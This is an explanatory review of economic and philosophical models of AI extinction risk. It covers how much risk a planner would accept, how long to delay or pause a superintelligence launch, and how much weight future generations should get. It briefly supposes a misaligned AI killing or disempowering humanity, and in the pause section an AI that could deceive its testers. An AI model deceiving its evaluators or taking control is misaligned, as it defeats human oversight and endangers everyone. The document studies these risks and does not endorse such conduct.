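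They test four levels of risk aversion (γ), from 0.7 to 2, each with a range of discount rates. They prefer 1.5, based on studies of individual behaviour. Utility is zero when people have only enough to survive, and it has a ceiling when γ is above 1. The table shows what their planner would accept at 30% growth. In the columns on immediate risk, a misaligned AI kills everyone immediately and an aligned AI brings lasting prosperity. In the columns on dates, extinction is certain but comes later.

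| γ | Highest immediate risk, 0.2% discount rate | Highest immediate risk, 3% discount rate | Earliest acceptable extinction, 0.2% discount rate | Earliest acceptable extinction, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | No comparison possible | Any risk short of certainty | Never acceptable | 20 years |
| 1 | 88% | 45% | 267 years | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.08% | 0.28% | 3,567 years | 196 years |
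| 2 | 0.0002% | 0.001% | 6,551 years | 379 years |

In the central case, with γ at 1.5 and a 3% discount rate, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. One passage in the paper prints this as 0.0028%, but the table and later discussion support 0.28%. With log utility (γ = 1) and the same discount rate, the limit is 45%. Raising γ from 1 to 1.5 affects the limit far more than the speed of growth does. At γ = 1.5, raising growth from 10% to 40% increases the acceptable risk only from 0.18% to 0.30%.

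Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher immediate risk because it cares more about the prosperity that follows. Their table supports this for log utility, where reducing the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the limit from 45% to 88%. At their preferred γ of 1.5, however, the same reduction lowers the limit from 0.28% to 0.08%. Utility has a ceiling in that case, so ordinary growth would eventually bring patient people almost the same utility, and rushing would gain them little while risking a long future.

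#### Why extinction can look acceptable if it comes later

For the planner in this calculation, certain extinction after 196 years is almost the same loss as a 0.28% risk of extinction today. At a 3% discount rate, all the years after the 196th together carry exp(−0.03 × 196), or about 0.28%, of the total weight. Utility is already so close to its ceiling that, before discounting, every year is worth nearly the same, so losing those years removes about 0.28% of the total value.

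People who died in year 196 would lose as much as people who died today. The date looks acceptable only because the planner gives their lives so little weight. At a discount rate of 0.2%, the planner accepts extinction only if it is more than 3,500 years away.

With log utility, faster growth also matters. At a 3% discount rate, the planner accepts extinction after 42 years because 30% growth would by then make people more than 300,000 times richer. Each doubling adds as much utility as the one before, so a short and very rich future can be better than a long one with slow growth.

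The same reasoning explains the limits for an AI that starts out aligned but can't correct its goals. Suppose the immediate risk is 0.003% and an uncorrectable AI would cause extinction after 50 years. In the central case, the planner accepts up to a 1.2% chance that the AI is uncorrectable. The years after the 50th account for about 22% of the total weight, so a 1.2% chance of losing them is an expected loss of a little under 0.28% of the total.

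Growiec and Prettner also run the comparison with their two formulas for a hazard that rises with consumption. If the hazard has a ceiling, the planner in the central case accepts a ceiling of about 0.009% a year, or 1 in 11,000. If it has no ceiling, they conclude that the planner would never choose AI, although their table leaves open the possibility that the planner would do so if the link between consumption and danger were too weak for their method to measure.

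#### How much the planner would pay for safety

Growiec and Prettner next assume that AI will be built regardless and ask what share of consumption the planner would give up, every year forever, to remove the risk of extinction. They report results only for log utility, because at higher values of γ the planner would either refuse to build AI or give up almost all consumption. The table uses 30% growth and a 3% discount rate.

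| Danger removed | Share of yearly consumption |
|---|---|
| Certain extinction after 100 years | 92% |
| A 10% chance of immediate extinction | 87.5% |
| A 10% chance of immediate extinction, then a 10% chance of extinction after 50 years | 94% |
| The same two dangers at 1% each | 25% |

The 87.5% comes from equating two losses of utility. In the risk-free future, average utility with later years discounted is about 20.8, so a 10% risk of extinction lowers it by about 2.08. With log utility, dividing consumption by eight also lowers utility by about 2.08, the natural logarithm of 8. Keeping an eighth of consumption, or 12.5%, leaves 87.5% to pay for safety.

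At 30% growth, consumption would recover from an eightfold cut in about seven years. People would be very poor at first, but after those seven years they would be richer than today and still getting richer. The result therefore depends heavily on that future growth, and is a poor guide to what people would pay without it. It also assumes that the money would remove the whole danger, whereas Jones's own 2025 spending estimate allows for safety measures that only partly work.

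#### How much a year of life is worth

The gap between the two models is large even when risk aversion is the same. At γ = 2, Jones's planner accepts a 4.9% risk in return for 10% growth, while Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts less than 0.001% for the same growth. The models' baseline growth and discount rates differ a little, but most of the gap comes from differences in how life is valued.

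Jones chooses the ceiling on utility so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at the subsistence level, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that level. For someone who spends $40,000 a year, subsistence would then be less than a dollar a year. With γ at 1.5, a year of life would be worth about 430 times a year's consumption, or roughly $17 million for that person.

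If we keep Growiec and Prettner's other central assumptions but value a year of life at six times consumption, the acceptable immediate risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%. With γ at 2, it rises from about 0.001% to about 8%. They describe their results as robust to a wide variety of parameter choices, but they don't vary this one. Their very low limits therefore depend on a higher value of life than the evidence Jones uses would support. Their estimates of willingness to pay change less because they use log utility. The 87.5% estimate falls only to about 80%.

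### Which lost benefits the models count

The models agree that extinction destroys all future utility, but they count different benefits of AI.

| Model | Income | Longer lives | Future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, choice of T | Growth from AI, with none otherwise | Left out | A population of constant size |
| Jones, one-off gamble | Growth beyond 2% a year | Included when AI halves the death rate | Births at a constant rate |
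| Growiec and Prettner | Growth beyond 1.75% a year | Left out | Only through the discount rate |

In Jones's one-off gamble, the discount rate and the birth rate matter only through their difference, which has a central value of 1%. That value fits an impersonal view, in which a planner discounts at 2% and counts newborns arriving at 1% a year. It also fits a person-affecting view, in which the planner discounts at 1% and counts nobody born later. The two views can therefore lead to the same acceptable risk.

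Growiec and Prettner leave out direct health gains, so their limits are lower than they would be if AI also cured diseases. They mention that AI might reduce other extinction risks by designing vaccines or enforcing nuclear disarmament, which would favour taking the risk, but that it might instead increase them, for example by designing deadly pathogens.

The welfare comparison also makes AI look better than it should by omitting a future included in their decision tree, in which transformative AI speeds up growth without taking over. It uses only the 1.75% baseline. If people could get 5% growth while staying in charge, the acceptable risk from a takeover would fall from 0.28% to about 0.17% in the central case.

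None of these calculations covers a collapse followed by recovery, or a life under AI rule that is worse than freedom but better than death. If people kept half their utility after permanent disempowerment, the planner would accept twice as high a chance of disempowerment as of extinction. The limits in the tables therefore apply only to extinction and are not directly comparable with survey estimates of p(doom) that include disempowerment.

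### Using one utility function for everything

In both models, the same parameter, γ, determines how quickly extra income loses its value, how willing people are to save for later, and how large an extinction risk they would accept. Economists can estimate γ from people's choices about money and work, but someone who saves cautiously needn't be equally cautious about human extinction. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge this problem and suggest a more general utility function that separates attitudes to risk from attitudes to time.

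The planner also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person faces the same chance of dying in both cases. But many people think extinction is worse, and Jones says this view could lead to lower limits. Growiec and Prettner offer an evolutionary reason for it. When one person dies, others can still have children, but after extinction nobody is left to do so.

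The ceiling itself might rise. Houlden reports Trammell's point that new products make wealth more useful. Someone with unlimited money a thousand years ago couldn't buy modern medicine. If AI raised the ceiling in Jones's γ = 2 case by a tenth, from 7 to 7.7, the acceptable risk at 10% growth would rise from 4.9% to about 14%. The size of that increase in the ceiling is only an illustration, but the possibility of a higher ceiling makes the low risk limits less secure. A planner who is confident that more of today's goods would add little to people's lives may still not know what an advanced AI might invent.

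### Who decides, and who gains

No single planner controls AI. Jones points out that AI companies are racing one another and don't bear the full risk they impose on everyone else. A company that would refuse the gamble if it could decide for the whole world might still take it, because a rival could expose everyone to the same danger anyway. The planner's limit is therefore useful for judging what companies do, but not for predicting it.

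The people who decide may also be unusually willing to take risks. Jones wonders whether entrepreneurs are closer to log utility (γ = 1) than most people. Growiec and Prettner think a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably make the decision, and that their careers suggest a low aversion to existential risk. They use the results for γ of 1 or less to represent these decision-makers. At a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, a decision-maker with log utility would accept a 45% risk for a population that, at γ = 1.5, would itself accept at most 0.28%.

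People with different incomes would choose differently even if they had the same γ. In Jones's first model with γ at 2, everyone wants the AI to run until their own consumption reaches 1.57 times today's US average. Someone on half the average would want it to run for about 11 years, with an 11% risk of extinction. Someone on twice the average would never turn it on. A single decision would therefore expose some people to more risk than they want or deny others gains they would accept the risk for.

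Jones also assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If instead only a fraction f of the population gets the growth while everyone shares the risk, a planner with log utility maximises exp(−δT)(v + fgT), and the best T becomes 1/δ − v/(fg). At 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, this is positive only if f is above 0.6. Otherwise the planner would leave the AI off, even though log utility justified a one-in-three chance of extinction when everyone gained.

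Growiec and Prettner describe welfare measures that give extra weight to equality, including one that counts only the worst-off person, but their calculations use total consumption regardless of who gets it. They warn that even an AI with broadly good aims could leave many people worse off.

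## Whether delaying AI forfeits its benefits

The planners in the last section decide whether to accept a gamble on AI, but people could also postpone it until the odds improve. While they wait, some of them die without the benefits, and humanity stays exposed to other dangers. In 2003 Bostrom concluded that even an enormous delay would be worth a small gain in safety, but in 2026 he concluded that the best delay is usually short. His conclusions differ mainly because he counted the interests of different people each time.

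### What a late start costs

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many lives humanity loses by settling the stars later than it could. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10¹⁰ people, for a total of 10²³ people alive at any time. If each person lives for about a century, a year's delay loses 10²¹ potential lives. That is tens of trillions per second, which Bostrom rounds to 10¹⁴. For digital minds running on computers, the figure rises to about 10²⁹ per second.

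The astronomer Milan Ćirković had published a much larger estimate in 2002, of at least 10⁴⁶ lives lost for each century that colonisation is delayed. He started from the rate at which the universe's usable energy runs down and assumed that a civilisation could have used all of it. Bostrom pointed out that no known technology comes close to this.

Bostrom concluded from these numbers that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, and that a reduction of one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay removes only a small part of the future, while extinction removes all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, starting 10 million years late loses about 1% of it, and raising the chance of extinction by one percentage point produces an expected loss of the same size.

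This comparison assumes an impersonal view with no discounting, and it leaves out the risk that humanity dies out while waiting. At an illustrative background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving a 10,000-year delay. On this view, the lives lost through delay are a minor reason to hurry, and the risk of extinction in the meantime is a much stronger one.

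*Astronomical Waste* became a standard source for the view that AI safety should come before speed. The EA Forum post *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* traces that view to *Astronomical Waste* and disputes it. The post rejects the idea that because AI could end humanity, it needs a different kind of analysis from housing policy, medicine or war. Someone who agrees will give more weight to the people AI could help soon.

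### Counting only people alive today

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left, roughly the difference between global life expectancy (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, and life expectancy rises to 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately.

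With a probability x of failure, launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, and hence x < 97.1%.

If success added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 33.3%. Making each year after the launch twice as good raises the two limits to 98.6% and 66.7%. Bostrom's high figure therefore depends on AI curing ageing, not just some diseases.

These limits apply to the chance that AI kills everyone. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might spare some or all people, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher still. He also stresses that going without superintelligence isn't safe, since about 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year.

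### How long to wait

A choice between now and never leaves out the most obvious option, which is to wait for safety research to reduce the risk. In Bostrom's timing model, people face a yearly mortality hazard m₀ of 1/40, or 2.5%, until the launch. A successful launch reduces it to m₁, which is 1/1,400. The risk of a failed launch starts at p₀ and falls as p₀exp(−kt), where k measures the speed of safety progress. If people launch after t years, their expected remaining lifespan is

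(1 − exp(−m₀t))/m₀ + exp(−m₀t)(1 − p₀exp(−kt))/m₁.

The first term is the years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. The best delay is

t = (1/k) ln[p₀(m₀ + k)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table shows some of the results.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Starting risk 95% |
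|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom's own table prints 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95% and a yearly fall of 1%, but his formula gives 31.4.

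Long delays make sense only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate or slow pace. A short wait is enough if the risk falls very quickly, and if it hardly falls at all, people die during the delay while the launch becomes hardly any safer.

The risk can still be large after a short delay. In the model, the best time to launch is when the risk has dropped to about 19% if it falls by 10% a year, but 69% if it falls by only 1% a year. Waiting longer would make the launch safer, but more people would die before it happened.

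#### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three assumptions. He applies a 3% discount rate, makes each year after the launch twice as good as a year before it, and lets additional years lose value as a life gets longer. For the last, he uses a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.26, taken from studies of how people value their own lifespans. The table adds these assumptions one at a time. Its first column of results shows the risk at which launching now would be as good as never launching, calculated from his inputs. The second gives his best delay when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

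| Assumptions | Break-even risk, now or never | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 9.4 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 44% | 11.3 years |
| Life also twice as good after the launch | 72% | 6.7 years |
| Extra years also lose value | 61% | 8.4 years |

Discounting has such a large effect on the break-even risk because it gives little weight to later centuries. At a 3% discount rate, the 1,400-year life is worth about 33 years of present life and the 40-year life about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much.

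The best delay changes much less, because it depends mostly on how mortality compares with the pace of safety progress. But when progress is slow, discounting can change the delay greatly. With a 50% starting risk that falls by 1% a year, a planner who doesn't discount launches immediately, while one who discounts at 3% waits 29 years. If the risk never falls, the discounting planner never launches.

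A higher discount rate favours waiting if life after an AI launch is no better than life now, only longer, but it favours an earlier launch if life afterwards is much better, because an impatient person wants the improvement sooner. But with a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, even an infinitely good life after the launch wouldn't justify launching while the risk was above 34%, because waiting would still improve the odds of reaching that life.

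### One formula, two answers

A simplified case shows how much depends on whose survival we count. It ignores the value of life before the launch and considers only the chance of reaching a successful launch. Suppose the launch risk p starts at 50% and falls by about 10% a year, as exp(−kt) with k = 0.105. Let m be the yearly chance of dying before the launch.

Waiting a little longer improves the odds of success at the rate kp. It also exposes the present chance of success, 1 − p, to the hazard m, at a cost of m(1 − p). It is best to launch when the two are equal, which happens when

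p = m/(m + k).

For an average living person, m is 2.5% a year. The launch should come when the risk reaches 0.025/0.13, or about 19%, which takes about 9 years. The full model gives 9.4 years for the same case, so leaving out life before the launch makes little difference.

Now suppose we count only whether humanity survives. Individual deaths no longer matter, because new people replace those who die. The relevant hazard is the background risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, which we assume is 0.1% a year for illustration. The launch should then wait until its risk falls to 0.001/0.106, or about 0.9%, which takes about 38 years.

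| Launch date | Risk at launch | A living person's chance of reaching a successful launch | Humanity's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After 9 years | 19% | 64% | 80% |
| After 38 years | 0.9% | 38% | 95% |

Both answers use the same launch risk and rate of safety progress. Waiting 38 years instead of 9 raises humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 95%, but it lowers the average living person's chance from 64% to 38%, because most people alive today would die before the launch. The disagreement is about whose survival matters, so learning more about AI wouldn't settle it.

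The length of the second wait depends on the background risk, which nobody knows well. The best delay would be about 17 years if that risk were 1% a year, and about 60 years if it were 0.01%. The example also assumes that a successful launch ends all other existential risk, which may not be possible.

#### Binder's general rule

The calculation for humanity is a version of a model that Binder published in 2021. As Bostrom summarises it, the model compares the accumulating background risk with the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. The best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. For example, if the chance of a successful launch is 80% now and will be 80.8% in a year, the proportional improvement is 1%, so waiting is worthwhile if the background hazard is below 1% a year.

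If the background hazard never falls below some fixed level above zero, the rule implies that humanity should eventually launch the system, however dangerous it remains. Extinction is certain in the long run without a launch, so any chance of success is better. This conclusion doesn't imply that the launch should be soon, and it no longer holds if people can reduce the background hazard towards zero another way.

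The formula also suggests why different actors would launch at different times. A government that saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction in war would launch when the launch risk fell to about 9%. For humanity as a whole, with a yearly background risk of 0.1%, the right level is about 0.9%. A safety advance that reduced the launch risk from 12% to 8% could therefore make matters worse, because the government would launch immediately instead of waiting for the risk to fall further.

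*How do AI timelines affect existential risk* uses a simpler rule, that delay tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined. The rule is a reasonable first guess, but it leaves out how quickly AI is getting safer. Waiting would only add other dangers if the risk from AI were 50% and would never fall, but it would reduce the total risk if AI risk were 5% and falling by half each year, even with a background risk of 1% a year. The post does mention that war, or a stock of unused computing power that lets AI advance suddenly, could increase AI risk during a delay, and that improvements in human thinking ability could reduce it.

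### Growing through a dangerous period

In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that even an impersonal view can favour faster economic growth, in an early version of the paper he later wrote with Trammell. His argument draws partly on Robert Hall and Chad Jones's work on health spending. Life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, so rich societies spend a larger share of their income on staying alive.

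Aschenbrenner applied this to existential risk. As Bostrom describes the argument, humanity can now build weapons that could destroy it but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth might increase the danger in the short run but improve humanity's long-run chances by shortening the time before people can afford that protection.

Suppose the dangerous period ends when income reaches four times its present level, and the risk of catastrophe until then is 0.1% a year. At 2% growth the period lasts about 69 years and the total risk is 6.7%. At 4% growth it lasts about 35 years and the total risk is 3.4%. If the faster growth also raised the yearly risk by half, the total would be 5.1%, still lower than with slow growth. But if it more than doubled the yearly risk, slow growth would be safer.

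The argument holds only under three conditions. First, the value of additional consumption must fall quickly enough that people prefer safety to more consumption as they get richer. This same property of utility determined how much risk Jones's planner would accept. Second, spending on safety must be able to reduce danger faster than new technology adds to it. Third, governments must spend the money. A rich country whose citizens would pay for safety might still spend too little, because much of the benefit goes to foreigners and future generations.

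The argument applies less well to growth from AI than to ordinary growth. If the main danger is the launch of a superintelligence, using AI to get rich sooner could cause the launch to happen before society can afford the extra protection. The argument is stronger for growth that provides more money for safety research without speeding up AI, such as growth from better crops or cheaper energy.

### Arriving quickly and then pausing

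So far, safety has improved at a steady pace. Bostrom thinks improvement would speed up once developers had a system capable of superintelligence, because researchers could study the system itself and use it to help with their work. He therefore separates the time needed to build such a system from any pause between building it and deploying it widely.

In all eight of his scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years of the pause and 25% for the next year. The rate then drops to 5% or 10% for five years and to 2% after that. The first 1.3 years nearly halve the risk, so a pause of about that length is often best.

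In one scenario, the capability is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause before launch is 1.3 years. If the planner can also speed up development, the best plan is to reach the capability immediately and still pause for 1.3 years, so the launch comes 1.3 years from now instead of 6.3.

At Bostrom's rates, the risk at launch would be about 20% on the slower route and about 26% on the faster one. The planner accepts the extra risk because the launch comes five years sooner and fewer people now alive die before it. Someone concerned mainly with humanity's survival would usually prefer the slower route, with the same pause at the end.

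Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice relies heavily on the burst of safety progress, and he assumes how large that burst would be. The case for hurrying towards the finished system would be much weaker if researchers learned little from having it, or if it could deceive them.

The best length for a pause also depends on the death rate during it. If mortality fell to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as the capability existed, the best pause in the scenario above would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3. Even the prospect of better medicine could matter. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence with a lower risk of dying than they now face over ten years.

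Bostrom also considers a planner who doesn't know how dangerous the system is and learns from tests. A test fails with a probability equal to the system's current risk, so it can expose a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The planner needs a rule for responding to results instead of a fixed launch date. In the same scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and reduces the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. Testing helps only if developers are willing to stop when a system fails.

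#### How a pause could go wrong

No planner controls the world's AI projects, and Bostrom lists many ways a real pause could backfire. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Development could move to secret projects, military programmes or less cooperative countries. Computing power could build up during the pause and make progress more sudden once it ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent.

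He finds a voluntary pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, because it needs no enforcement and ends when a rival catches up. But he thinks any lead is now only a few months, so a single company would fall behind if it paused for 1.3 years, which is often the optimal length in his model.

Governments could impose a longer pause, but with a greater risk that they would keep it too long or exempt the military. An international ban would avoid some of these problems, but would require strict enforcement everywhere, which might become oppressive. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might agree on something more limited, such as suspending large training runs for a fixed time while inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

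### Objections to counting only the living

Some objections accept Bostrom's focus on living people but question his assumptions about their lives. His main results leave out the chance that medicine will extend life without superintelligence. He shows what would happen if mortality fell, but doesn't estimate how likely that is. If people could expect another 100 years without superintelligence, the best delay in the simplified example would rise from 9 years to about 17.

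He also assumes that everyone gets the longer life. If only one person in ten did, the average remaining life after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 77%. He treats death as the worst result, but a failed launch that left people alive in lasting misery would be a greater loss than the 40 years his model counts.

Living people also want different launch dates. In the simplified example, someone with 10 years left would launch after about three months, while someone with 60 years left would wait about 12 years. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He rejects the view that a life is complete at about 70, which would favour the young and a later launch. He argues that people may lose interest in further years mainly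 because of the illness and loneliness that now come with age.

#### What people want, and whether they agree

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. He suspects that most ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but his guess is far below Bostrom's figures. With the risk-aversion coefficient of 0.26 and no discounting, a person would accept a 93% risk of death to live 1,400 years instead of 40.

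People may also care about others more than about their own lifespans. Bostrom expects the effects of this to roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want to hurry for their parents'. But he considers only concern for people who are already alive, and leaves out the wish that humanity should continue, which could be strong even in someone with no particular descendants in mind.

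Häggström considers consent a separate requirement. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement even if the operation would increase life expectancy, and Bostrom's surgical analogy omits the question of who agrees on humanity's behalf. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. That standard would still expose a large minority to a risk they had rejected, but it is much stricter than any test AI companies now have to pass.

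#### Future generations and the 97% figure

Häggström also objects to Bostrom leaving out future generations. Bostrom states openly that he does this, and writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström thinks this disclaimer lets Bostrom disown conclusions that policymakers may still act on. He also thinks researchers are responsible for which side of a question they publish first.

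In online replies to similar criticism, Bostrom said that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct on its own, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view. He finds it useful to work out the implications of each part separately, as he had done for the impersonal view in earlier papers. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future. That is true, but giving future people less weight is different from giving no weight to whether they ever exist.

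Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says his probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that sacrifice monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations has a reason to think the 97% chance of extinction is worse, because the surviving 3% could have descendants.

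Bostrom answered that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. The figure is only the risk below which launching would raise life expectancy under simple assumptions, and his later models add some of what it leaves out. He also said that killing people at random may be morally different from allowing a risky technology to develop, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance beforehand. These are good reasons to distinguish the two options, but they don't show that the loss of all future generations should count for nothing.

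Even modest concern for those generations would change the timing. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and living people are willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of people not yet born. In Bostrom's basic model, they could then wait almost 20 years instead of 9, and the risk of extinction at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

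## Counting the people who would never be born

Counting future generations, as Bostrom did in 2003 but not in 2026, can make extinction look so bad that every other problem seems trivial. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. Killing the last 1% adds relatively few deaths, but Parfit thought it would make the war many times worse because it would prevent every life that might have followed.

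### The argument for astronomical value

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) argues that on many theories of value, even a small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value. He recommends maximising the probability of an outcome without an existential catastrophe, a rule he calls maxipok. Ord makes a similar case in *The Precipice* and complains that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing such catastrophes.

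The argument is a multiplication. If, for illustration, 10 billion people lived in each century and humanity lasted another billion years, there would be 10¹⁷ future lives. Reducing the chance of losing them by one in a billion would then save 100 million lives in expectation, more than almost any charity could hope to save.

Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, follows Ord in calling this the trivial model. It multiplies the value of humanity reaching its full potential by the chance of getting there. That chance depends on the risk in every future century, but people who use the model can easily consider only the risk in this one. A project that makes the next hundred years safer may not reduce the risk after that. The model also assigns no value to partial success, such as surviving for 1,000 centuries and then dying out.

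The argument also needs some ethical premises. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead accepts four: it is important that people exist in the future, additional periods of flourishing do not diminish in value, we should not discount future benefits, and we should maximise expected value even in a one-off gamble with a tiny chance of success. Beckstead concludes from these that reducing existential risk is probably the most urgent global priority.

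### Why a dangerous future is worth less

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad raises an objection compatible with all four answers. He argues that people who think existential risk is high have less reason to consider reducing it astronomically valuable. He starts from a model that Ord himself devised.

Suppose each century that humanity survives has a value v, every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value happens afterwards. The expected value of the future is then

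v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving it secures this century's value, v, and the expected value of everything after it, v(1 − r)/r, which together come to v/r. The gain is therefore

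fr × v/r = fv.

The level of risk cancels out of the calculation. Reducing a 20% risk by a tenth adds two percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5v, a gain of 0.1v. Reducing a 2% risk by a tenth adds only 0.2 points, but to the chance of a future worth 50v, so the gain is the same. As Ord noticed, there is little future to save when the risk is high and little risk to remove when it is low, and no level in between gives a better result.

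Halving a large risk may be harder than halving a small one, so one could instead compare equal reductions in percentage points. This comparison weakens the pessimist's case further, because removing one percentage point gains 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%.

Cutting this century's risk by 10% would still gain a tenth of a century, or 80 billion years of life for 8 billion people. But most projects achieve far smaller reductions. A project that cut the risk by a trillionth of its level would gain about 0.8 years of a single life, and Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

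#### Growing populations and lasting protection

Later centuries might be worth more than this one, because there could be more people or their lives could be better. Thorstad lets the value of a century grow in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, or to the square or cube of that number. Cubic growth could happen if humanity spread through space in every direction at a steady speed. The table gives the gain from reducing this century's risk by a tenth.

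| Growth in a century's value | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

Growth makes safety more valuable at every level of risk, but the increase is far larger when risk is low than when it is high. The 60.5v in the cubic case is substantial, but it requires expansion to begin soon and continue for many centuries. Thorstad doubts that this will happen, partly because demographers expect the population to shrink.

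Sittler shows that if the population grows exponentially, just fast enough to offset the risk of extinction, each future century contributes as much expected value as the last. At a 10% risk per century, growth of about 11% a century would be enough. World population more than tripled over the last century, but nothing physical can grow exponentially forever.

New institutions might also reduce risk for a few centuries, or in principle for all future centuries. If each century carries a risk r and has value v, reducing the risk by a fraction f in every century would gain fv/((1 − f)r). At a 20% risk, a 10% reduction would gain only five-ninths of the value of one century, and even a 90% reduction would gain just 45v.

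### What the time of perils changes

The time of perils hypothesis supports the astronomical argument by dropping the assumption that risk stays constant. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later century. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000v, counting this century itself. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, so the gain is 20v, which is 200 times the gain under constant risk.

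If the dangerous period lasts N centuries and the risk afterwards is s, Thorstad's formula for the gain is

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s.

The first term is the gain during the dangerous period and cannot exceed v. Almost all the astronomical value comes from the second term, which shrinks quickly as N grows. In the table, r is fixed at 20% and f at 10%.

| Later risk per century | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
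|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

One sentence in the paper gives 160v for two dangerous centuries followed by a 0.1% risk, but its formula and table both give 16v.

Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend and a long life would follow, protection is worth a lot. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

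The risk also has to stay low. At 0.1% a century, half the 20v comes from centuries more than 69,000 years away. If the risk went back to 20% after 1,000 safe years, the gain would be only about 0.3v. After 10,000 safe years, it would be about 2v. The astronomical argument is therefore weak for someone who expects humanity to get through the next century and then have a long but temporary period of low risk.

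### Could risk stay low for thousands of centuries?

Sittler describes how risk could fall over time. If a few causes, such as great wars and pandemics, account for most of the danger, a civilisation that had survived for 1,000 centuries would almost certainly have dealt with them. Risk might also fall once people had invented every possible major technology and survived them all, a condition known as technological maturity.

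Getting there could be deadly, however. If 500 inventions each carried an independent 1% chance of extinction, humanity would have less than a 1% chance of surviving them all. Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn in which a black ball is a technology that destroys its inventors. The urn may never run out, in which case every new draw would carry some risk. Even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction per century would leave only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a billion years.

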